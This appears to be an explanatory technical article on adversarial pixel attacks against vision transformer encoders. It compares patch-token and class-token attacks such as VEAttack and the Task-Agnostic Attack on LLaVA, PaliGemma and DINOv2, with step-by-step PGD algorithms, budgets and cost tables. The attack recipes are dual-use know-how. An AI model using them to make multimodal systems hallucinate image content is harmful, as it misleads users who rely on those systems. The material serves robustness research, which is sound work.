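# Adversarial attacks on the patch tokens of vision transformer encoders

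## Patch tokens, class tokens and what an attacker can change

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small square patches and computes a vector, called a patch token, for each. Many vision transformers also compute a class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image. A vision transformer often serves as the vision encoder of a larger system, in which a later part turns the vectors into a label, a depth map or a sentence. An adversarial attack on the patch tokens changes the pixels so slightly that a person may see no difference, but it changes the patch tokens greatly. Any later part that takes those tokens as input then receives false information about the image.

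Encoders make attractive targets because so many systems share them. Developers commonly download a public encoder and add their own part for a particular task. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) lists classification, segmentation, depth estimation, retrieval and question answering among the uses of one common encoder. The researchers call an attack "task-agnostic" if it needs only the encoder and no knowledge of the task or the parts that come after.

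### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, which applies the transformer, until then mainly an architecture for text, to images with as few modifications as possible. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patch size $P$ is divided into $N = HW/P^2$ patches. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image with a patch size of 14 has 16 patches along each side, or 256 in total. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, or 588 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector of fixed length (1,024 in the "Large" model size). The class token, at this stage a learned vector that is the same for every image, goes in front of the 256 patch vectors. The network then adds a position embedding to each of the 257 vectors, because otherwise it would treat the patches as an unordered set.

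The sequence now passes through a stack of layers, 24 of them in the Large size. Each layer does two things in turn:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the whole sequence after layer $\ell$, LN normalises each vector, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only operation that moves information between tokens.

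Self-attention computes three further vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update token $i$, the layer compares its query with the key of every token $j$, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $D_h$ is the length of the query vector. Queries and keys determine how much token $i$ takes from each other token, and values determine what it takes. An attacker can disturb either. The Large model runs 16 of these operations ("heads") side by side in every layer, each with its own queries, keys and values, and combines the results.

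The terms after the plus signs are residual connections. They make each layer add a correction to a token instead of replacing it, so a patch's token carries a contribution from that patch's pixels through every layer. The class token does not start from any pixels, so all the information it ends up with about a particular image comes through attention from the values of the patch tokens.

Patch tokens are also mixtures by that point, because they have taken in information from one another in every layer. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding that large models reuse some patch tokens to store information about the whole image, and that these tokens lose their local content.

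### Who uses which token

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI, one for images and one for text. Training on 400 million images with accompanying text moved each image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from those of other texts. CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It can then classify images "zero-shot", without training on the classes in question. A user runs the class names through the text encoder and picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's. In the transformer version of CLIP, the image vector is a linear projection of the last layer's class token (*TuneVLSeg*, a segmentation benchmark paper, 2024), so the final patch tokens play no part in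 the choice of label.

Vision-language models do the reverse. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which joins CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder (Large size, patch size 14) to Vicuna, an open language model. A single learned matrix, the projector, maps each patch token to a vector of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The language model receives these vectors and the user's text as one sequence, without the class token.

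Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights frozen and trained only LLaVA's projector and language model, so an attacker can download the same encoder that LLaVA uses. The layer that supplies the patch features also matters to an attacker. Liu and colleagues compared features from the last layer with features from the layer before it. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the earlier features gave 90.92% accuracy and the last-layer features 89.96%. They guessed that the last layer's features focus more on global, abstract properties of the image. Another possible reason is that CLIP's training loss uses only the class token from the image encoder, so the last layer's patch outputs have no effect on the loss.

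Many of the attack experiments use LLaVA-1.5, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced. It replaces the earlier version's single-matrix projector with a two-layer network and changes the input size to 336 by 336 pixels. This gives 24 patches a side, or 576 in all, the same as the number of visual tokens that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports for LLaVA's language model.

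Tasks that need a prediction for every region of an image also depend on patch tokens. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel a category, and depth estimation assigns it a distance. *DINOv3* (2025) tested its encoder on both tasks by applying a linear transform to the frozen patch outputs.

A system may use a token that the training loss was not applied to directly. According to Marouani and colleagues, most pre-training methods, including CLIP's, apply their loss only to the class token. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches, apply it only to patch tokens. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) uses one loss that compares the class tokens of different crops of an image and another that trains the model to produce the right output at masked patches.

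An encoder can also work without a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried classifying from the average of the patch tokens instead. This performed very badly at first, but only because of the learning rate, and with a suitable one it did about as well as using a class token. In such an encoder, an attacker can target only the patch tokens and whatever the system computes from them.

### The attacker's limits

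An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a model go wrong. Pulfer and colleagues describe image classifiers as robust but not secure, because their predictions mostly survive added noise or JPEG compression but not a carefully chosen change of low amplitude.

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much any single pixel value can change. Common image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by at most four levels, about 1.6% of the range. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, and an attack typically changes nearly all of them. Pulfer and colleagues therefore also fix an average measure, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which is equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels.

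Budgets vary a good deal between papers, so success rates at different budgets are not directly comparable. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an attack on patch tokens, uses 2/255 and 4/255 for its main results and up to 16/255 for attacks on unfamiliar models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) starts at 0.05 of the pixel range, nearly 13 levels, and goes up to 0.20, or 51 levels, which is hard to call imperceptible.

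Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, whereas a targeted attack has to make it give a particular one, such as a description of an ambulance for a photograph of a tank.

The attacker's knowledge comes in three grades:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has the whole system, including the language model's weights, and can compute how each pixel affects the final answer.
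- In a gray-box attack the attacker has part of the system. Here that part is the vision encoder.
- In a black-box attack the attacker has none of the system's weights. One way forward is to send in images and study the outputs. Another is to build the adversarial image on a different model, the source model, and try it on the target model. Success of that kind is called transfer.

Mei and colleagues use the term this way. Zini and colleagues use "white-box" to mean full access to the encoder alone, so readers can't tell from the label in a paper's abstract what access its attacker had. Encoder-only access is attractive to an attacker because the encoder is a small part of the model and different models can share it. In the four vision-language models Zini and colleagues attacked, the encoder accounted for between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model has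 the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter one.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Nearly all these attacks use projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker first picks a loss $L$, a number that grows as the attack gets closer to its goal. The network is differentiable, so backpropagation gives the gradient of $L$ with respect to every pixel. One step is then

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x_0-\epsilon,\; x_0+\epsilon]}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_t))\big)$$

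where $x_0$ is the clean image, $x_t$ the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ the step size. Each pixel value moves by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the clip puts it back within the budget if it has strayed outside. A further clip keeps it within the valid range of pixel values.

Mei et al. take 100 steps of 1/255 each. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 can reach its maximum of 124 in four steps, so most of the run is used to revise which values should rise and which should fall. In their pseudocode, Pulfer et al. and Zini et al. both use the gradient itself for the step instead of its sign, so pixels with small gradients move less.

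If an attack's loss is a smooth distance between the attacked features and the clean ones, its gradient is zero at the clean image, where the distance is at its minimum. Zini and colleagues start their untargeted attack from a copy of the image with a minute amount of random noise, which gives the attack a gradient to follow. PGD also produces fractional pixel values, which image files do not store. Pulfer and colleagues round the result, save it as a PNG file and load it again before testing, so their scores are for images that somebody could send.

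### How the damage is scored

Researchers judge an attack by how it affects performance on the later task. For captions, they usually use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions people wrote for the same image, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. Higher scores are better and can exceed 100. Mei and colleagues report 115.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on clean images from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. VQA accuracy scores answers to questions about images. An answer gets full marks if at least three human annotators gave it, and partial marks if one or two did.

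POPE tests for hallucination with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of objects present that get a "yes"). Liu and colleagues report F1 scores between 84.2 and 87.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the three parts of the test. If half the true answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7 without using the image, so a fall from 85 to the mid-60s can already mean that the model is getting no useful information from the image.

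To compare tasks, papers convert scores into a reduction rate, which is one minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score. Equal damage to the encoder's output can still produce a smaller reduction in question answering than in captioning, because a language model can guess the answers to some questions from their wording, while a caption has to come from the image.

### The older target: the class token

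Before researchers turned to patch tokens, the obvious way to attack a CLIP encoder was to change the vector that CLIP itself uses. Mei and colleagues write out two forms of this attack as baselines. With $z_{cls}$ for the clean class token and $\tilde z_{cls}$ for the class token of the altered image $\tilde v = v + \delta$, they are

$$\text{AttackVLM-ii:}\quad \tilde v = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; -\cos(\tilde z_{cls}, z_{cls})$$

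$$L_2\text{ attack:}\quad \tilde v = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \|\tilde z_{cls} - z_{cls}\|_2^2$$

AttackVLM-ii, which comes from work on black-box attacks, turns the class token away from its clean direction. The $L_2$ version moves the token as far as possible from its clean value in Euclidean distance. It comes from a method for hardening CLIP that trains the encoder on adversarial images generated this way.

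This attack targets CLIP's own classifier directly, but it affects LLaVA only indirectly, because LLaVA never receives the class token. The gradient runs from the class token back to the pixels, and the changed pixels then alter the patch tokens on the next pass through the network. Neither formula contains a patch token, so PGD finds the pixel changes that move the class token most, which are not necessarily the changes that do the most harm to the patch tokens. For instance, it may be enough to shift the class token's attention from some patches to others while the patch tokens stay much the same.

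Measurements by Marouani and colleagues are consistent with this. In DINOv2 and in DeiT-III, an encoder trained on labelled images, the normalisation step before attention leaves the class token with a negative cosine similarity to the patch tokens, while the patch tokens remain positively similar to one another. The two kinds of token point in different directions, so a large change in one does not guarantee a large change in the other. The degree of separation may differ in CLIP.

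The indirect attack still does a lot of harm. Mei and colleagues ran AttackVLM-ii at a budget of 4/255 against two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo-9B, another open vision-language model. The average CIDEr score on COCO fell from 104.8 to 21.2, a reduction of 79.8%, so AttackVLM-ii is a strong baseline for attacks on patch tokens to beat.

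## The basic attack: pushing patch features away from their clean values

To attack the patch tokens, an attacker uses them in the loss instead of the class token. The attacker runs the clean image through the encoder once and stores its patch tokens, then uses PGD to search for a small pixel change that makes the new patch tokens as different as possible from the stored ones. This requires no label, caption or question, and no part of the system after the encoder.

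Attacks on a network's internal features are older than vision transformers. In 2019, *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* described an attack on convolutional networks that moves an image's features at a chosen layer towards those of another image. The attacks below are untargeted, so they move the features away from their clean values without aiming for any particular endpoint.

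### The algorithm step by step

1. Run the clean image $v$ through the encoder and store its patch tokens $z_1, \dots, z_N$. These stay fixed.
2. Run the current altered image $v+\delta$ through the encoder to get new tokens $\tilde z_1, \dots, \tilde z_N$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each new token and the stored token for the same patch, and take the average.
4. Backpropagate through the encoder to find how each pixel affects this average.
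5. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers it.
6. Clip the pixels to the budget and the valid range, then go back to step 2.

The quantity that the attack lowers is

$$S(\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\tilde z_i \cdot z_i}{\|\tilde z_i\|\,\|z_i\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the clean and attacked tokens starts at 1, because an unaltered image gives the same tokens, and its lowest possible value is −1, where every token points in the opposite direction from its clean value.

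Mei and colleagues write the objective of VEAttack as

$$\tilde v = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; -\cos\big(f_V(v+\delta),\, f_V(v)\big)$$

where $f_V$ is the encoder with only the patch tokens as output. This is the AttackVLM-ii formula with patch tokens substituted for the class token. It does not specify how to get a single cosine from several hundred tokens. On their conference poster, Pulfer and colleagues specify the average across patch tokens, as in the list above, and the Downstream Transfer Attack, a method aimed at fine-tuned copies of an encoder, also uses an average token cosine similarity. One could instead join all the tokens into one long vector and take a single cosine, but then tokens of greater length would count for more.

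A successful attack often makes the model fluently describe something that isn't in the image. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder of PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, by altering a photograph that the model had captioned as three dogs on leashes sniffing the ground near a fire hydrant. The new caption was "A cat is eating a dead mouse on a table." The attack pushed the patch tokens away from their clean values without aiming for any particular caption, and the language model could still turn the new values into a sentence.

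### The Task-Agnostic Attack

The Task-Agnostic Attack of Pulfer and colleagues uses the same loop with an additional stage at the start. The attacker runs a set of $N_T$ training images through the encoder $f$, averages their features, and subtracts this mean from both the clean and the attacked features before comparing them:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{k=1}^{N_T} f(x_k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_z = \cos\big(f(x_a)-\mu,\; f(x_0)-\mu\big)$$

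Here $x_0$ is the clean image and $x_a$ the altered one. The features can be the class token, the patch tokens or a combination. Each step then lowers the loss:

$$x_a \leftarrow x_a - \alpha\,\nabla_{x_a}\mathcal{L}_z$$

followed by the clip. The training images need no labels, and the attacker can reuse the mean for every image attacked on the same encoder.

An attacker can fix the allowed distortion and disturb the features as much as possible, or fix the amount of disturbance and look for the smallest distortion that achieves it. The researchers chose to fix the allowed distortion because this makes attacks easier to compare.

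The Task-Agnostic Attack uses a step size $\alpha$ of 0.0004, 50 steps and a cap of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. The cap is a misleading measure of the attack's strength. If the program uses the sign of the gradient, as PGD normally does, 50 steps of 0.0004 can change a pixel value by at most 0.02, or about five levels out of 255, so no change reaches the cap of eight. The results are also for images at 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels. VEAttack at 4/255 has no such average limit, so its root-mean-square change can be as high as four levels. The Task-Agnostic Attack may well make a smaller average change than VEAttack, even though its cap is twice as high.

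Pulfer and colleagues' pseudocode also starts the attack from the clean image, with no added noise. The gradient of cosine similarity is zero there, as it is for a distance, so the first step depends on rounding errors.

The resulting images survive conversion to PNG files, but Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is not resilient to transformations such as resizing and flipping. This limits the attack in practice, because many services resize images before a model processes them.

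### Why subtract the mean

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin. If the tokens of all images share a large common component, the angle between any two of them is small, even when the images are very different.

Suppose a token has two dimensions and the mean over many images is (10, 0). The clean token is (10, 1) and the attacked token is (10, −1). The 10 is common to all images, so only the second number holds information about this one, and the attack has reversed it. The raw cosine similarity is

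$$\frac{10\cdot 10 + 1\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

which suggests that almost nothing has happened. After subtraction of the mean, the tokens are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine similarity is −1, the lowest possible value.

Now suppose the attack had moved the token to (10, 3) instead. The raw cosine similarity would again be about 0.98, but the centred tokens, (0, 1) and (0, 3), would point the same way, so their cosine similarity would be 1. An attack on the raw cosine could therefore gain about as much by tripling the feature that describes the image as by reversing it. For a small angle $\theta$, $1-\cos\theta$ is approximately $\theta^2/2$, so when the common component dominates, the raw cosine behaves much like a squared distance.

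Pulfer and colleagues checked whether real encoders have such a common component. For each image in the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they joined the class token to the average patch token, then took the mean over all images. In every model, the means varied widely across dimensions. They were especially far from the origin in DINO ViT-B (the predecessor of DINOv2, in the "Base" size), CAE ViT-B and MSN ViT-L, all trained on images without labels.

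The researchers call centring necessary for meaningful cosine similarities, but it had a small effect in their own ablation. They attacked four Base-size encoders with and without centring and measured classification accuracy on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. Centring lowered the accuracy after the attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for MAE (a masked autoencoder), from 10.4% to 9.9% for MSN, from 5.6% to 5.4% for DINO, and from 0.4% to 0.2% for DINOv2.

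The test left little room for larger gains, because the uncentred attack had already removed at least 87% of each model's clean accuracy. A smaller budget would have been a better test. The gains also do not follow the distance of the mean from the origin. DINO ViT-B has one of the most distant means and gained 0.2 points, while MAE, which the researchers do not single out, gained 3.0. Centring has a sound geometric justification and adds little computation, but an attack can evidently work without it on these encoders. VEAttack omits it and compares raw patch tokens in its objective.

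### Which layer to attack

Every layer of the encoder produces patch tokens, and an attacker can use any layer's tokens in the loss. Pulfer and colleagues tried all 12 layers of DINOv2 ViT-S, the small version, at 40 decibels. They measured classification accuracy and segmentation quality on PascalVOC, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. The segmentation score is mean intersection over union, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. Clean images scored 96.3 for classification and 81.4 for segmentation.

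Attacking the last layer's patch tokens reduced the scores to 0.1 and 11.5, and attacking the layer before it was nearly as effective (2.0 and 14.1). The attack was weakest at layer 5, where the scores were 72.6 and 50.1. Layer 3 gave a much stronger attack (18.7 and 21.3) than any of the four layers after it, so depth alone does not explain the pattern.

The researchers were not surprised that attacking the last layer worked best, since their classification and segmentation heads take its tokens as input. They did not explain why attacks on the middle layers were weak. LLaVA takes its features from the second-to-last layer, so the same reasoning suggests attacking that layer. The Downstream Transfer Attack also selects which layer to attack.

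### Cosine similarity against other losses

Cosine similarity is not the only way to measure how far tokens have moved. Mei and colleagues repeated their attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with Euclidean distance and with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The scores after each attack were as follows (lower means a stronger attack):

| Loss | COCO CIDEr, 2/255 | COCO CIDEr, 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, 2/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, 4/255 | POPE F1, 2/255 | POPE F1, 4/255 |
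|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Euclidean distance | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| KL divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 | 70.0 | 60.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 42.8 |

At 2/255, cosine similarity lowers the CIDEr caption score to 10.8, compared with 46.9 for Euclidean distance and 70.0 for KL divergence. Mei and colleagues describe cosine similarity as the best loss on every benchmark and budget, but their table has one exception. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about COCO photographs, KL divergence does more damage at 4/255, with a score of 33.2 against 38.4 for cosine similarity. KL divergence is also unusually sensitive to the budget, as its caption score halves between 2/255 and 4/255, while the Euclidean score falls by only about a sixth.

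A poor choice of loss can cancel the benefit of attacking the patch tokens. At 4/255, the Euclidean attack on patch tokens lowers CIDEr only to 39.6, whereas the $L_2$ attack on the class token, which also uses a Euclidean measure, lowers it to 25.2.

Mei and colleagues suggest that a Euclidean loss may concentrate the change in a few dimensions of the tokens. If the projector is not very sensitive to those dimensions, little of the change reaches the language model. In their account, a cosine similarity loss changes the direction of the features as a whole, so more of the change reaches the language model.

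They offer this as a possibility but did not test it. The ablation compares only the final task scores, which are also consistent with several other explanations. A direct test would measure how each loss spreads its change over the dimensions of a token, and how much of that change remains after the projector.

The formulas suggest two other reasons. First, an attack can increase Euclidean distance by making a token longer without changing its direction. Doubling the token (3, 4) to (6, 8) moves it a distance of 5 but leaves the cosine similarity at 1. If the language model depends mainly on a token's direction, this change has little effect. Second, Euclidean distance has no upper limit for a single token, so an attack can score well by moving a few tokens very far. Each token's cosine similarity can fall only from 1 to −1, so any further reduction in the average has to come from other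 tokens. The ablation does not test these reasons either.

*PA-Attack* (2026), which adds components to an attack on the encoder, complicates the idea that the basic attack changes everything at once. Its heatmaps show how far each token moves from its clean state during the attack on COCO, Flickr30k (another set of captioned photographs) and TextVQA (questions about text in images). The plain encoder attack concentrated its changes on a few token positions throughout. The exact measurement is uncertain because the text refers to token features and the caption to token attention. The attack could also still change many dimensions within each token. There is no matching heatmap for the Euclidean loss, so the result can't show which loss spreads its changes more widely.

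Some attacks still use squared-error losses. Zini and colleagues base theirs on mean squared error, though their largest budget is more than ten times 4/255.

### How many steps and how large a budget

VEAttack needs few steps. Mei and colleagues found that 10 steps reduced performance by 84.4%, and that 50 steps were competitive with the standard 100. The 84.4% figure presumably refers to COCO captions, because the full 100-step attack lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's TextVQA accuracy by only 73%. If so, 10 steps achieve about nine-tenths of the full attack's 94% reduction on COCO. Since a pixel value can reach the 4/255 limit in four steps, 10 steps are enough to reach the limit and then revise some of the changes.

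Mei and colleagues report that a larger budget increases the damage, but that the effect levels off at about 8/255. Going from 4/255 with 100 steps to 8/255 with 50 steps lowered COCO CIDEr from 7.1 to 5.5 and TextVQA accuracy from 10.1 to 9.4. When *PA-Attack* repeated VEAttack at 8/255, CIDEr was 5.3 and VQAv2 accuracy was 36.3, compared with 38.4 in the original run at 4/255. TextVQA accuracy fell further, to 6.5, so the levelling off is less clear on that task.

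For captions, much of the plateau arises because CIDEr cannot fall below zero, and an attack that has already cut it from 115.5 to 7.1 can lower it little further. For question answering, a model can sometimes answer without the image. *PA-Attack* gives the example of a model that still answered "black and white" when asked the colour of the zebras in an attacked photograph. But guessing cannot account for all of the remaining 36% on VQAv2, because VT-Attack, an earlier attack on the encoder's visual tokens, brought the same model down to 21.4% at only 4/255. VEAttack's objective therefore did not lower accuracy as far as possible. Mei and colleagues suspect that the plateau comes from a gap between the encoder's output and the features after the projector, but they did not test this hypothesis either.

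The Task-Agnostic Attack shows the effect of distortions below the plateau. Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma with three amounts of average distortion. At 45 decibels, a root-mean-square change of about 1.4 levels, the CIDEr caption score fell from 131.4 to 33.0. It was 16.4 at 40 decibels (2.5 levels) and 3.6 at 35 decibels (4.5 levels). Accuracy on the open-ended questions in VQAv2 fell from 76.9 to 53.4, 41.6 and then 28.5. Most of the damage to captions was thus already present at 45 decibels, while question answering kept getting substantially worse as the distortion grew.

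VEAttack lowers the scores of newer models less. *PA-Attack* tests it with 300 steps and a budget of 8/255 on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 73.3 to 58.2 and InternVL2's from 62.5 to 46.4. Qwen3-VL's score fell further on ODinW-13, a test of finding objects in images, from 35.5 to 14.4. InternVL2's POPE score fell from 88.6 to 63.8. The four scores fell by an average of 33.4%, compared with 81.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B at the same budget. The LLaVA average covers different tasks, two of them captioning, so part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Even so, the attack cut Qwen3-VL's question-answering score by only about a fifth, with twice the usual budget and three times the usual steps. The near-total collapse of LLaVA-1.5's captions therefore does not reliably predict how current models will behave.

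### What the attack costs

The main practical advantage of an encoder-only attack is that no gradient has to pass through the language model. Mei and colleagues compared the computing time of such an attack with that of VT-Attack and two white-box attacks, APGD and an ensemble attack, all on LLaVA-1.5-7B. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, used here to attack the model's final answer. The ensemble attack combines several white-box attacks.

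| Attack | Access | COCO CIDEr | Hours on COCO | TextVQA accuracy | Hours on TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 1.33 | 37.1 | 0.42 |
| APGD | White-box | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| Ensemble | White-box | 3.1 | 41.9 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| VT-Attack, 1,000 steps | Gray-box | 12.2 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 64.8 |
| VEAttack, 4/255, 100 steps | Gray-box | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| VEAttack, 8/255, 50 steps | Gray-box | 5.5 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

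At its standard settings, VEAttack took 8.5 hours on COCO, a third of APGD's time, and damaged the captions more. The white-box ensemble attack took almost five times as long as VEAttack but was stronger on both tasks. It reduced TextVQA accuracy to zero, while VEAttack left it well above zero. An attacker with full access, plenty of time and a single target task still does better with the ensemble.

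The time savings are approximate because Mei and colleagues estimated the hours for the white-box attacks by scaling up from runs on a subset of the images. The eightfold saving they report over the ensemble attack is for the 5.3-hour run, which has half the steps and twice the budget of the standard attack. With the standard 8.5-hour run, the saving is about fivefold. The roughly thirteenfold saving over VT-Attack is also due in large part to VT-Attack's use of 1,000 steps.

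The table understates the saving for an attacker who targets several tasks. A white-box attack uses the correct answer to one task in its loss, so the attacker has to run it again for each task. VEAttack produces a single altered image for all of them.

Mei and colleagues' attack also uses little memory. In a test on image–text retrieval, where a system matches pictures with captions, it needed 3.13 gigabytes and took under 11 minutes. Two attacks designed for that task, SGA and DRA, needed 9.14 and 10.31 gigabytes and took about 14 and 27 minutes. All three attacks succeeded on more than 98% of queries.

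Including the language model in the attack takes much longer and does little more damage. Mei and colleagues tried a combined loss that also covers the hidden states of LLaVA's language model, the vectors it computes in each layer. The run on COCO took 3 hours 11 minutes instead of 52 minutes. At 4/255, the CIDEr score on Flickr30k was 5.4 with the combined loss and 6.3 without it, where a lower score means a stronger attack. On COCO the combined attack was slightly weaker, at 7.3 against 7.1.

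## Patch tokens against class tokens: the experiments

An attack's strength depends on its loss, budget and number of steps as well as the tokens it targets, so VEAttack's results on LLaVA alone don't establish that patch tokens are the better target. A fair comparison changes only the tokens in the loss. Mei and colleagues made such a comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Pulfer and colleagues made one on DINOv2.

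### The same loss on different tokens

Mei and colleagues used cosine similarity throughout and put the class token, the patch tokens or both in the loss. Lower scores mean a stronger attack:

| Tokens in the loss | COCO CIDEr, 2/255 | COCO CIDEr, 4/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, 2/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, 4/255 | POPE F1, 2/255 | POPE F1, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
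| Class token | 43.6 | 25.5 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 69.4 | 59.1 |
| Class and patch tokens | 22.0 | 10.5 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 59.2 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 42.8 |

At 2/255, the class-token attack lowers the caption score from 115.5 to 43.6, the combined attack to 22.0, and the patch-token attack to 10.8. On all three tests, the patch-token attack at 2/255 does more damage than the class-token attack at twice that budget, 4/255.

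The ablation's class-token row uses the same formula as AttackVLM-ii, which *PA-Attack* also tests on this model with the same budgets. AttackVLM-ii scores 41.3 and 26.3 on COCO, compared with 43.6 and 25.5 for the class-token row, and the two differ by at most 2.5 points on all six scores. These differences roughly indicate how much results vary between runs, and the 33-point gap in caption scores at 2/255 is far larger.

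Pulfer and colleagues attacked two sizes of DINOv2 at 40 decibels and measured classification accuracy and segmentation quality on PascalVOC:

| Tokens in the loss | ViT-S, classification | ViT-S, segmentation | ViT-B, classification | ViT-B, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
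| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

The attacks rank in the same order as on LLaVA, although the encoder, its training and the tasks all differ. This ranking therefore does not seem to depend on whether the training loss covered the patch tokens, as DINOv2's did and CLIP's did not. On ViT-B, the patch-token attack harmed segmentation slightly more than an attack that used the segmentation head's own loss, which left a score of 8.9.

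### Why adding the class token weakens the attack

In all ten comparisons in the two tables, the combined attack falls between the other two in strength, although one might expect a loss on all the tokens to be at least as strong as a loss on only some of them.

This is probably because both goals share one pixel budget. At each step, a pixel value can move either up or down. If the class token's gradient and the patch tokens' gradient point in opposite directions, the pixel follows the larger one. Some pixels then move in a direction that changes the class token but has little effect on the patch tokens, or even restores them. This doesn't help an attack on LLaVA, which uses only the patch tokens.

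This explanation works only if the class token has a large weight in the loss. If the combined loss were an unweighted average over the class token and LLaVA-1.5's 576 patch tokens, the class token's share would be below 0.2%, and removing it could hardly lower the caption score from 22.0 to 10.8. Mei and colleagues give no formula for the combined loss, but they probably computed a separate cosine for the class token and added it to the one for the patch tokens.

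It is also unclear how much weight the DINOv2 experiment gave the class token. Pulfer and colleagues may have joined it to the average patch token, as they did when they measured each encoder's mean features. If so, the class token made up half of the vector, and the attack could lower the loss by shifting the average patch token without changing many of the individual patch tokens much.

Mei and colleagues conclude from their ablation that the patch tokens are enough to represent the visual information. That would explain why adding the class token brings no benefit, but not why it does harm. Neither team tried a range of weights for the class token, the obvious test of the shared-budget explanation.

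### Systems that use the class token

Attacking patch tokens works best on LLaVA, which is not very surprising because LLaVA receives only patch tokens from the encoder. The DINOv2 classification result is harder to interpret. If the classifier takes the class token as its input, as image classifiers often do, then attacking the patch tokens beat attacking that input directly by 0.1% to 7.9%.

Pulfer and colleagues do not say which of the last layer's tokens their classifier takes as input, but they do say that in their tests across different encoders, the segmentation head receives every patch token with the class token joined to it.

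In their layer-by-layer results, attacking the last layer's patch tokens changed the final class token less than attacking the class token itself, but reduced classification accuracy more. The class-token attack lowered the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked class tokens at the end of the network to −0.8 and accuracy to 7.5% (the small difference from 7.9% suggests a separate run). The patch-token attack lowered the similarity only to −0.3, but it lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

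The simplest explanation is that the classifier also uses patch tokens, perhaps averaged and joined to the class token. This isn't certain, because a token's cosine similarity doesn't determine which class a linear classifier will choose. Still, the DINOv2 result is weak evidence about systems that use only the class token.

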